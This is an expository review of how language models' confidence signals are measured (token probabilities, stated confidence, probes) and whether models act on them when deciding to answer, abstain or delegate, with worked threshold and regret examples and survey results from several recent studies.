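# Heuristic and calibrated use of self-knowledge in language models

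## Confidence, calibration and metacognition in language models

Large language models produce text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and those probabilities are informative about how reliable the model's answers are. An answer is wrong more often when the model gave several alternatives almost the same probability than when it gave that answer nearly all the probability. A confidence signal is any quantity in or from a model that predicts whether its answer is correct. Researchers ask how good these signals are, and whether models act on them when they must choose between answering a question, declining it (abstention), passing it to a teammate, an expert or a tool (delegation), or betting on their answer. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) place both questions under metacognition, the psychologists' term for assessing and regulating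 one's own thinking, though they note that researchers on language models have not settled on one definition.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, run while setting up an experiment at Google DeepMind. The team gave Gemma a thousand factual questions with four options each. They told it to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if that likelihood exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to request advice from an all-knowing second model. In a later run that made Gemma answer 93% of the questions, its accuracy was only 53.7%. The team had also rescaled the model's probabilities to match its actual record as closely as possible, so an answer with a probability of 30% should be wrong about 70% of the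 time. Yet Gemma still answered most questions, outputting "5" on fewer than 5% of them at thresholds below 80% and on only 34.4% at thresholds above 80%. This was not because it couldn't output "5", since 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold.

Gemma's output probabilities predicted better than chance which questions it would get wrong, yet under the first prompt its decision to answer hardly changed with the threshold. The decision may not have depended on this confidence signal, may have depended on it with a badly placed cut-off, or may have depended on something else, such as a habit of answering or superficial features of the question. Distinguishing these explanations requires being clear about what "confidence" refers to and how researchers measure it.

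### Reading confidence from a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a prompt lists four options and ends with "Answer:". The researcher looks up the logits z₁ to z₄ of the tokens "1" to "4", sets the rest of the vocabulary aside, and computes

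pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + exp(z₃/τ) + exp(z₄/τ)]

The temperature τ flattens the probabilities when it is larger than 1. With logits of 8, 4, 2 and 0 and τ = 1, the first option gets 98%. With τ = 4.1, the value that Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the options get 57%, 22%, 13% and 8%. The probability of the chosen option is the model's token-probability confidence. This confidence predicted GPT-4o's errors well. When the team grouped answers by confidence, the error rate fell almost in a straight line as confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97).

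Some researchers prefer to measure how spread out the whole set of probabilities is. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options share it equally. Both kinds of measure require the probabilities, which several companies do not release, so for some Claude models Ackerman sampled the same question repeatedly and counted how often each answer came up. Both are also less informative for models that reason at length before answering, because these models have usually settled on an option by the time they output it and give it nearly all the probability, whether it is right or wrong.

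Open-ended questions have no option tokens whose probabilities can be compared, and the probability of a single answer is split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing the model an answer it had produced and asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)", called P(True), is a token-probability measure that works for any answer.

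A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is; the confidence it states is called its verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten labels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain"; other teams ask for a number from 0 to 100, before or after the attempt. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the only option for many commercial systems. But the stated number is generated text, and it can be useless. In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B for a numerical rating on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. More than 98% of its ratings were 100, although none of the four models he compared got even half the questions right.

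The remaining method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes a question. Researchers record the activations for questions whose answers they have already graded, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer is right. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it, because the probe was trained on graded examples and may compute something that the model never does. Kadavath and colleagues built a similar predictor called P(IK), for "I know". They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, before any answer, what share of 30 sampled answers would be correct. They retrained the whole model along with this output, so P(IK) measures what a model can learn to predict about itself more than what information it already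 had.

These measures need not agree, because they track partly different things.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

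Take ten questions and three imaginary models, each of which gets six right and four wrong.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all | 60% on all | Yes | 0.50 |
| Model B | 99% on all | 95% on all | No | 1.00 |
| Model C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | Yes | 0.71 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which questions to skip. Model B's confidence is close to 100% on every question, yet a cut-off at 97% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Model C has some calibration and some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting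 each tie as half gives an AUROC of (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. This is near the top of the range Ackerman measured for token probabilities in models released in 2024 and 2025, which was 0.5 to 0.75.

Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Model B, with one bin for each of its two confidence levels, has an ECE of 0.39.

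Real models show the same pattern. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances on each of 100 reasoning problems, both before and after solving it. For the ratings given afterward, GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.41, close to Model B's results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.53. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, met the team's standard on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.11. With only 100 problems, differences in the second decimal place mean little, but a gap as wide as GPT-OSS's is unlikely to be due to chance.

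Poor calibration is the easier of the two defects to repair. Anyone with graded examples can rescale a model's confidences, and the AUROC doesn't change as long as the confidences stay in the same order. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's before and after scores, and for GPT-OSS the combined score had an ECE of 0.06. Rescaling would not help Model A. The repair also depends on having the right kind of graded questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) recalibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions, then used it with a 75% threshold to decide which questions small open models should answer in another set. The models scored worse than when the prompt just told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

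### Monitoring and control

A confidence signal can be calibrated and discriminating without affecting behavior. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished monitoring from control. They described thinking as having an object level, which does a task such as searching memory for a name, and a meta level, which tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, which starts, changes or stops the task. In their account of recall, a quick feeling of knowing determines whether a person searches memory at all. Once a candidate answer comes to mind, the person's confidence in it determines whether they say it, keep searching or give up.

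For a language model, evidence of monitoring is evidence that some signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC measures that separation, but a researcher computes it from the answer key after the model has finished. Control requires that the signal change what the model does next. Cao and colleagues looked for this in the same nine models by checking whether low confidence led to longer reasoning, and it did not do so consistently in any of them. The Claude models often wrote less on questions they had given high confidence ratings, while several open-weight models wrote more on them. This evidence is only suggestive, since reasoning length is just one thing a model might adjust, and a problem it has no hope of solving may deserve little effort.

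A model can also withhold many answers without monitoring whether they are right. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items and, on most items, asked each model after it answered whether to keep or withdraw the answer. He measured monitoring as the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on each task, although nearly all of them were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was on average 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

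Five other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without control, but his data fit a lack of monitoring equally well, since a model that couldn't detect its errors would also keep everything. For Gemini 3 Flash, the scores that Cao and colleagues collected support his interpretation, because they show that the model can rank its own answers. However, those scores came from different items, and Gemini got between 88% and 99% of Cacioli's items right on the four tasks he graded for plain accuracy, so it had few errors to withdraw.

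Many results on abstention have the same ambiguity. Moon told versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer trivia questions only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained on 5% to 6% of the questions. When Moon made Tulu 3 and three similar small models answer everything, they answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. As Moon points out, a bad score could come from either of two failures. Tulu 3 may have judged nearly all its answers more than 75% likely to be right, a failure of monitoring, or it may have disregarded the threshold, a failure of control.

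### The 2022 claim and later findings

The claim that models "mostly" know what they know comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Its P(IK) score reached an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out trivia questions, but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a word-completion task it had not trained on. They warned that such a predictor might have learned how hard questions are in general rather than what this particular model knows.

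Later work has confirmed the core finding, with qualifications. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report that calibration and discrimination both vary with the task, the subject, the model and how researchers elicit confidence. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that calibration deteriorated in models trained on human feedback, and that a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored it. Moon measured a similar shift in four families of open models. The excess of confidence over accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and preference optimization, where it learns to favour the answers that raters prefer.

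Results are most mixed for verbal confidence. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that, across ten models and five datasets, stated confidence had essentially no correlation with accuracy until the researchers trained the models to predict their own success. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested did much better without special training, so it is too early to say in general whether models can state their confidence accurately.

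These findings all concern monitoring. Kadavath and colleagues showed that answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more accurate than the rest, but the researchers, rather than the models, sorted the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control to be more limited, and find that models often fail to use their internal signals to regulate their behaviour.

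## What separates using confidence from following a rule of thumb

To find out whether a model uses its confidence, a researcher has to know which choices it would make if it did. A confidence-based policy depends on the model's confidence c in its answer to the question at hand and on the payoffs for answering, abstaining or delegating. The payoffs determine a threshold τ. The model answers if c is at least τ, and otherwise abstains or delegates.

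A model that follows a rule of thumb doesn't use its confidence, c, to decide what to do. The rule may be a fixed habit, such as answering everything, or it may depend on surface cues. These are features of the question that an outside observer could also see, such as its topic, length or answer type. For example, a model that follows the rule "delegate every question that asks for a number" delegates a question about the year the French Revolution began as readily as one about the population of an obscure village.

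If two questions look alike, but the model knows one answer and is guessing at the other, only a confidence-based policy treats them differently. When a larger penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence threshold for answering, a model that uses its confidence should change its decisions only on questions where its confidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. A rule of thumb might make the model more cautious whenever a prompt mentions a penalty, but it would not pick out those questions.

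### When to abstain

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the threshold for a simple scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability c of being right, the expected score from giving it is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means when

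c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would earn an expected 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the same answer would earn an expected 0.6 points. Raising λ from 0 to 1 raises the threshold by 50 percentage points, but raising λ from 10 to 100 raises it by only 8, so even a perfect policy might change few of its decisions between λ = 10 and λ = 100.

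The same rule appears in several forms. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from a threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), so that a 75% threshold comes with a penalty of 3 points and a 90% threshold with a penalty of 9. In Moon's prompts a wrong answer earned nothing and an abstention earned t points. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one w and an abstention a, the threshold is always

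τ = (a − w)/(r − w)

and both of these scoring rules give τ = t. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects the rule to one that Chow published in 1970, under which a classifier declines to answer when its chance of error exceeds a fixed cost, here 1 − t. With two possible labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a threshold below 50% never leads to an abstention. By the same reasoning, a calibrated model choosing among four options has no reason to abstain until λ exceeds 1/3.

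### When to delegate

Suppose a team earns one point for each correct answer, whether it comes from the model or from its teammate. Answering earns c points on average, and delegating earns q, the teammate's chance of being right. The model should answer when c is higher than q and delegate when c is lower. This is the general formula again, with r = 1, w = 0 and a = q. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) draws the same connection, treating the fixed cost in Chow's rule as the known accuracy of an expert.

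Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the rule for image and text classifiers that can pass cases to a person, following earlier work by Mozannar and Sontag. In their version, q is the expert's chance of being right on a given case at a given time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A classifier that kept its early-morning threshold would keep passing the radiologists healthy cases that it was now more likely than they were to judge correctly.

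The teammate's accuracy can also differ between kinds of question. If the teammate is excellent at dates and poor at names, the threshold should be higher for dates, so a confidence-based policy would delegate more date questions. A surface cue is therefore evidence of a rule of thumb only if it affects the decision other than through q. If consulting the teammate carries a penalty k, the threshold drops to q − k. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives this rule for a pair of models, where passing a question to the second model requires extra computation.

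### Four questions and the cost of a bad policy

In this example, a calibrated model has confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on four questions, and its teammate has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The first and third questions ask for a number. The table shows the chance of a correct team answer under four policies.

| Policy | Q1, numeric (c = 0.9) | Q2 (c = 0.6) | Q3, numeric (c = 0.4) | Q4 (c = 0.2) | Expected correct | Regret |
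|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based | answer, 0.9 | answer, 0.6 | delegate, 0.5 | delegate, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Always answer | answer, 0.9 | answer, 0.6 | answer, 0.4 | answer, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Always delegate | delegate, 0.5 | delegate, 0.5 | delegate, 0.5 | delegate, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Delegate numeric questions | delegate, 0.5 | answer, 0.6 | delegate, 0.5 | answer, 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

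The last column is the regret, the expected score lost by departing from the best available choice. Delegating numeric questions is worse here than either fixed habit, because the model delegates the question it knows best and keeps the one it knows least. Ackerman found a similar pattern in several models, which delegated more often on factual questions with numeric answers even though they did better than average on them. The rule delegates two of the four questions, just as the confidence-based policy does, so we can't tell from the delegation rate alone which policy a model follows.

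The regret from one bad decision in a delegation game is the distance between c and q. When wrong answers carry a penalty, it is (1 + λ) times the distance between c and the threshold. With c = 0.8 and λ = 10, this gives 11 × 0.109, or the 1.2 points from before. Wang and colleagues divide by 1 + λ to compare regret across penalties.

Regret can come from answering too often or from delegating too often. To compare the two, Ackerman takes the regret from answering when the teammate was the better choice, subtracts the regret from delegating when the model was the better choice, and divides by their sum. Always answering scores +1 and always delegating scores −1. A positive score indicates an answering bias, meaning the model answers more often than its confidence and the payoffs justify. The numeric rule loses 0.3 by answering the fourth question and 0.4 by delegating the first, so it scores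 (0.3 − 0.4)/0.7, or −0.14.

All these calculations assume that the model's confidence is accurate. Wang and colleagues compute regret from the confidence a model states, so low regret shows only that the model's decisions fit that confidence. An overconfident model can have little regret and still lose many points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, GPT-5-nano had about fifteen times the normalized regret of Qwen3-Next-Thinking, another 2025 model, at penalties of 10 or more. Yet Qwen scored lower, because it stated an average confidence of 94% while getting most of its answers wrong.

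### Why the two policies are hard to tell apart

Suppose the numeric questions in the example were the third and fourth instead. Delegating them would give the same four decisions as the confidence-based policy and the same expected score of 2.5. If the teammate's accuracy rose to 0.7, the model would answer only the first question under the confidence-based policy, for an expected score of 3.0. Under the numeric rule, it would still answer the first two, for an expected score of 2.9, so policies that make different decisions can still have nearly equal scores.

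Real questions often create this difficulty, because the features that make a question look hard tend to make it hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If each model got half the questions right and their errors were independent, that figure would be 50%. When questions are hard for models in general, an observer can predict many of a particular model's errors without knowing anything about its internal state.

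The team distinguishes public information about correctness, which any model could extract from the question, from private information, such as whether this particular model has recalled the fact. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, they gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two larger models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. After fine-tuning to predict success from the question alone, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and about equally good at predicting Llama's.

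A rule of thumb built on public information can even look calibrated. Model C in the earlier table had a confidence of 80% on five questions and 40% on the other five. Suppose the 40% group consists of all the questions that ask for a number. Model C could then have produced all its confidences by checking the answer type, and it would still be perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.71. But it could not tell a numeric question it knows from one it doesn't.

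### Partial correlation and its limits

One remedy is to ask whether confidence still predicts a model's decisions among questions with similar surface cues. Partial correlation does this statistically. The researcher predicts each decision from the cues, predicts each confidence from the same cues, and then correlates what is left over from the two predictions. For a single cue z, the partial correlation between confidence x and the decision to answer y is

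r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose that confidence and answering have a correlation of 0.49, and that how easy a question looks has a correlation of 0.7 with each. Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the partial correlation between confidence and answering, controlling for how easy the question looks, is zero. Confidence and answering are no more correlated than apparent ease would make them by itself.

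Ackerman applied this method to delegation decisions. He controlled for question length, the share of non-letter characters, and each dataset's labels, such as topic, answer type and human-rated difficulty. Where he had token probabilities, he also had each model estimate what share of college-educated people would get the question right. Kumaran and colleagues used regression, a related method, with three controls. They measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options shuffled, scored how easily a search could retrieve relevant text, and summarized the question's wording and subject in ten numbers.

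Such controls remove only part of a confounder's effect when the confounder is measured imprecisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings had a reliability of 0.4 (about 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature). In 10,000 repetitions, a spurious link remained after controlling for ratings 92% of the time.

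How easy a question looks to a model is at least as hard to measure as how hot a day feels. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* extends the formula to include the reliability of the control. If the control in the example above had a reliability of 0.4, the partial correlation would be 0.37 instead of zero, even though the cue explained the whole correlation. More data makes a false conclusion more likely. With reliability at 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 19% for 300 observations and 76% for 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger sample. Ackerman acknowledges that his controls may not have removed every surface cue.

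Partial correlation can also understate the role of confidence. A model may be less sure of obscure questions because it knows less about them, and controlling for obscurity then removes part of the real effect of confidence. One of Ackerman's measures can understate that role too, because it uses whether the model got the question right in an earlier test as a stand-in for its confidence. As he notes, a model can score well on this measure only if its internal signal predicts correctness and the model uses that signal. Entropy is a more sensitive stand-in because it doesn't require the signal to be accurate.

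We can't tell where a model's threshold for answering lies from the correlation between its confidence and whether it answers. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 0.1 may show a clear correlation, yet lose many points if the threshold should be 0.5.

### Four failures that look alike

A model that answered when it should have delegated may have gone wrong in one of four ways. The table describes four imaginary models, each given the four questions from the example and a teammate whose accuracy is 0.5. All four answer every question, for an expected 2.1 correct answers.

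| Failure | Confidence on the four questions | Why the model answers everything |
|---|---|---|
| No useful signal | 0.525 on each, its average accuracy | 0.525 is above 0.5, so answering is the best it can do |
| Unread signal | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Its decisions don't depend on its confidence; it has a habit of answering |
| Wrong threshold | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | It compares its confidence with 0.1 instead of 0.5 |
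| Outweighed signal | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | It compares its confidence with 0.5, but first adds 0.4 for any short question, and all four are short |

Other measurements would tell these models apart. Only the model with no useful signal has an AUROC of 0.5. Given longer versions of the same questions, the model with the outweighed signal would delegate the third and fourth, while the others would keep answering. Given much harder questions, with confidences below 0.1, the model with the wrong threshold would start delegating, but the one with the unread signal would not.

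The failures also need different repairs. A researcher can take a model's confidence and apply the correct threshold outside the model. In the example, this would raise the expected score from 2.1 to 2.5 if the model didn't read its signal, used the wrong threshold, or let something else outweigh the signal. It wouldn't help the model with no useful signal. So if an external threshold improves the score, that is good evidence that a usable signal exists, but it doesn't show why the model failed to use it.

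Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the study of perception, makes part of this distinction by separating sensitivity, or discrimination, from the criterion, the cut-off for acting on a signal. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses the framework to assess language models and treats a response to risk as a shift in the criterion.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted an equation that covers more of the failures. They predicted each abstention from the threshold T stated in the prompt, the model's confidence C and the question's difficulty D. From the fit they calculated the instructed threshold at which a model would be equally likely to answer or abstain:

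T* = shift + scale × C + adjustment × D

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have T* = C, so its scale would be 1 and its shift and adjustment would be 0. A scale near 0 suggests that the model is not using its confidence signal, a shift far from 0 suggests that it is applying the wrong threshold, and a large adjustment suggests that difficulty is outweighing confidence. The equation cannot show whether the signal is useful, because it does not include whether the answers were right. Errors in measuring C also push the scale toward 0, so a low scale may reflect poor measurement even when the model uses the signal.

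The calculation also fails for a model that ignores T, because each term has the effect of T in its denominator. This happened with Gemma 3 27B under its first prompt, where the effect of T was too small to distinguish from zero.

Moon tried to test how models use the threshold, separately from how they judge their own confidence, by supplying the confidence himself. He showed small open models from 2024 and 2025 one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where a perfect rule-follower scores 1 and a policy that ignores the threshold scores 0, the average across 12 versions of four models was 0.037. OLMo 3's decisions depended heavily on the stated probability, so the result suggests that it had trouble applying the threshold. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as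 much on their own P(True) as on the stated probability, so Moon could not fully separate the threshold from the signal in those models.

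## What the confidence signals in a model track

Each imaginary model in the last section had one confidence per question, but a real model has several, which may disagree, so its behavior may depend on one and not another.

### Stated confidence and later abstention

Kumaran measured how well a model's token-probability confidence and its stated confidence each predict whether an answer is right and whether the model will later stand by it. He borrowed the design from experiments in which a rat chooses between two ports based on a smell, then decides how long to wait for a reward. In phase 1, the model answered a question, and Kumaran computed its token-probability confidence with a temperature fitted on other questions. In a separate request, he showed the model its answer and asked for its confidence, as one of ten labels or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentioned abstaining.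 In phase 2, he showed the model the question and its answer again, and it chose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. Kumaran told it to be cautious and warned it that some questions had no correct option.

He first tested four models, released between 2024 and 2026, that answered without reasoning. They took MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. On both tests, every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the decisions to abstain tracked correctness to some extent.

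Kumaran then computed two AUROCs for each signal. One is the usual measure of discrimination between right and wrong answers. The other is the chance that a random answer the model kept had higher confidence than a random answer it withheld. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The table gives both AUROCs on SimpleQA.

| Model | Stated label: correctness | Stated label: abstention | Stated number: correctness | Stated number: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
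|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both tests, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for stated labels and from −0.05 to +0.25 for stated numbers. For token probabilities, it was within 0.06 of zero in six of the eight combinations of model and test. The exceptions were Gemma 3 (+0.14) and GPT-4o (+0.10), both on SimpleQA. Removing the warning from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the contrast between the signals remained.

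Four reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode) took the same tests and two harder ones. Their stated labels had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS's labels predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of 0.83 but its correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

The comparison with token probabilities is much weaker for these models. Token probabilities are nearly all close to 1 at the end of the reasoning, so for two of the tests Kumaran cut the reasoning off 95% of the way through and had the model name its current answer. Even so, token probabilities predicted correctness worse than the stated labels in four of the seven combinations where he could compute them. The gap for token probabilities was again near zero on average, but a signal that barely predicts either outcome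 will have a small gap whatever it tracks.

### A noisy estimate or a readiness to commit

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence tracks the truth. Model C from the earlier table was calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness. If it kept the five answers at 80% confidence and withheld the five at 40%, its confidence would predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1, and the gap would be 0.29. A model that decides by comparing a signal with a threshold uses only that signal, but whether its answer is correct also depends on facts the signal doesn't capture.

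Kumaran therefore contrasts two accounts of stated confidence. Let z be the model's evidence that its answer is right.

- Account 1: stated confidence = z + noise
- Account 2: stated confidence = z + d, where d is a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right

Under both accounts the model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, so both produce a gap. To tell them apart, Kumaran used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for z. As in partial correlation, he kept only the residual, the part of stated confidence that this stand-in did not predict. He argues that under Account 1 this residual is only noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness, while under Account 2 it contains d and should predict only abstention.

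After Kumaran removed token probabilities from stated labels, the residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's labels kept about 90% of their above-chance ability to predict abstention, while GPT-4o's kept only 17%. When Kumaran instead removed stated labels from token probabilities, the residual predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63). Token probabilities therefore contain information about correctness that stated labels lack, and decisions to abstain partly follow that information.

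This pattern fits Account 2, but the case against Account 1 depends on whether the noise affects only the report or also the decision. Noise that affects only the report could not predict the decision. But if the model compares the noisy total with its threshold, as Kumaran describes, noise that lowers the total also makes abstention more likely, just as a low d does. Such noise could be a lasting misjudgment. For example, a model might overrate an answer because it looks familiar, and so both report high confidence in it and stand by it. The residual analysis shows that something besides the evidence in the token probabilities affects both the report and the decision, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

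The experiment's format may also have strengthened the link between the rating and the decision. For both, the model assesses a finished answer shown in the prompt, whereas the token probabilities come from when it chose that answer.

### Activations and steering in Gemma

If a model forms its readiness to commit before anyone asks about abstaining, its activations should already contain that readiness. Kumaran recorded Gemma's activations at the token just after its answer, before the phase 2 prompt, and trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later commit or abstain. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.64 in Gemma 3 27B, while the decision probe reached 0.94 and 0.95. At the end of the question, before the answer, the decision probe for Gemma 4 reached only 0.68, so most of this information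 appeared once the model had answered.

A probe of this kind finds a direction in activation space along which one outcome scores higher than the other. The directions for correctness and for the decision were almost perpendicular in both models. Gemma 4's answers fell into two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 16% of the answers, close to the model's abstention rate of 15%.

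The difference between the two AUROCs is not very surprising. Gemma computes its decision from nearly the same text, with no randomness in its choice of output, so its activations can contain almost everything that determines the decision. But whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world, and the activations can't reveal facts that the model never learned.

Kumaran also tested whether such directions affect decisions by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it runs. He made one pattern by subtracting Gemma 4's average activations on the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from its average on the 100 with the highest. He made a second pattern the same way from token probabilities, then removed from each pattern whatever it shared with the other. Steering with the stated-confidence pattern toward low confidence made Gemma 4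 abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The token-probability pattern also changed how often the model abstained, as a similar pattern had in an earlier steering study of Gemma 3.

In Gemma 4, the decision is sensitive to both signals, and neither is just a by-product of the other. Kumaran could not repeat this separation in Gemma 3 because the two patterns were too similar, so the evidence for a distinct stated-confidence component comes from one test on one model.

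### How the choice of signal changes the verdict

On SimpleQA, the stated confidence of Qwen 3 235B in its non-reasoning mode predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of 0.88. Its token probabilities predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did (0.73 against 0.63), but predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of only 0.67. Qwen therefore acts on its stated confidence but under-uses the confidence in its token probabilities, so a researcher who measured only one of these signals would reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

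The second conclusion matters more for the expected score because it identifies a better signal that the model could have followed. Wang and colleagues compute regret from stated confidence, which can entirely miss the loss from not following that signal. But the results for reasoning models show that token probabilities are not always the better signal. A study of under-use should therefore report how well its chosen signal predicts correctness before judging whether the model ignores it. This is one reason signal quality matters in delegation games.

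Models also express confidence in ordinary words such as "perhaps" and "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use each phrase consistently, even if their usage differs from a person's. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, and averaged these estimates over all sentences containing a given phrase.

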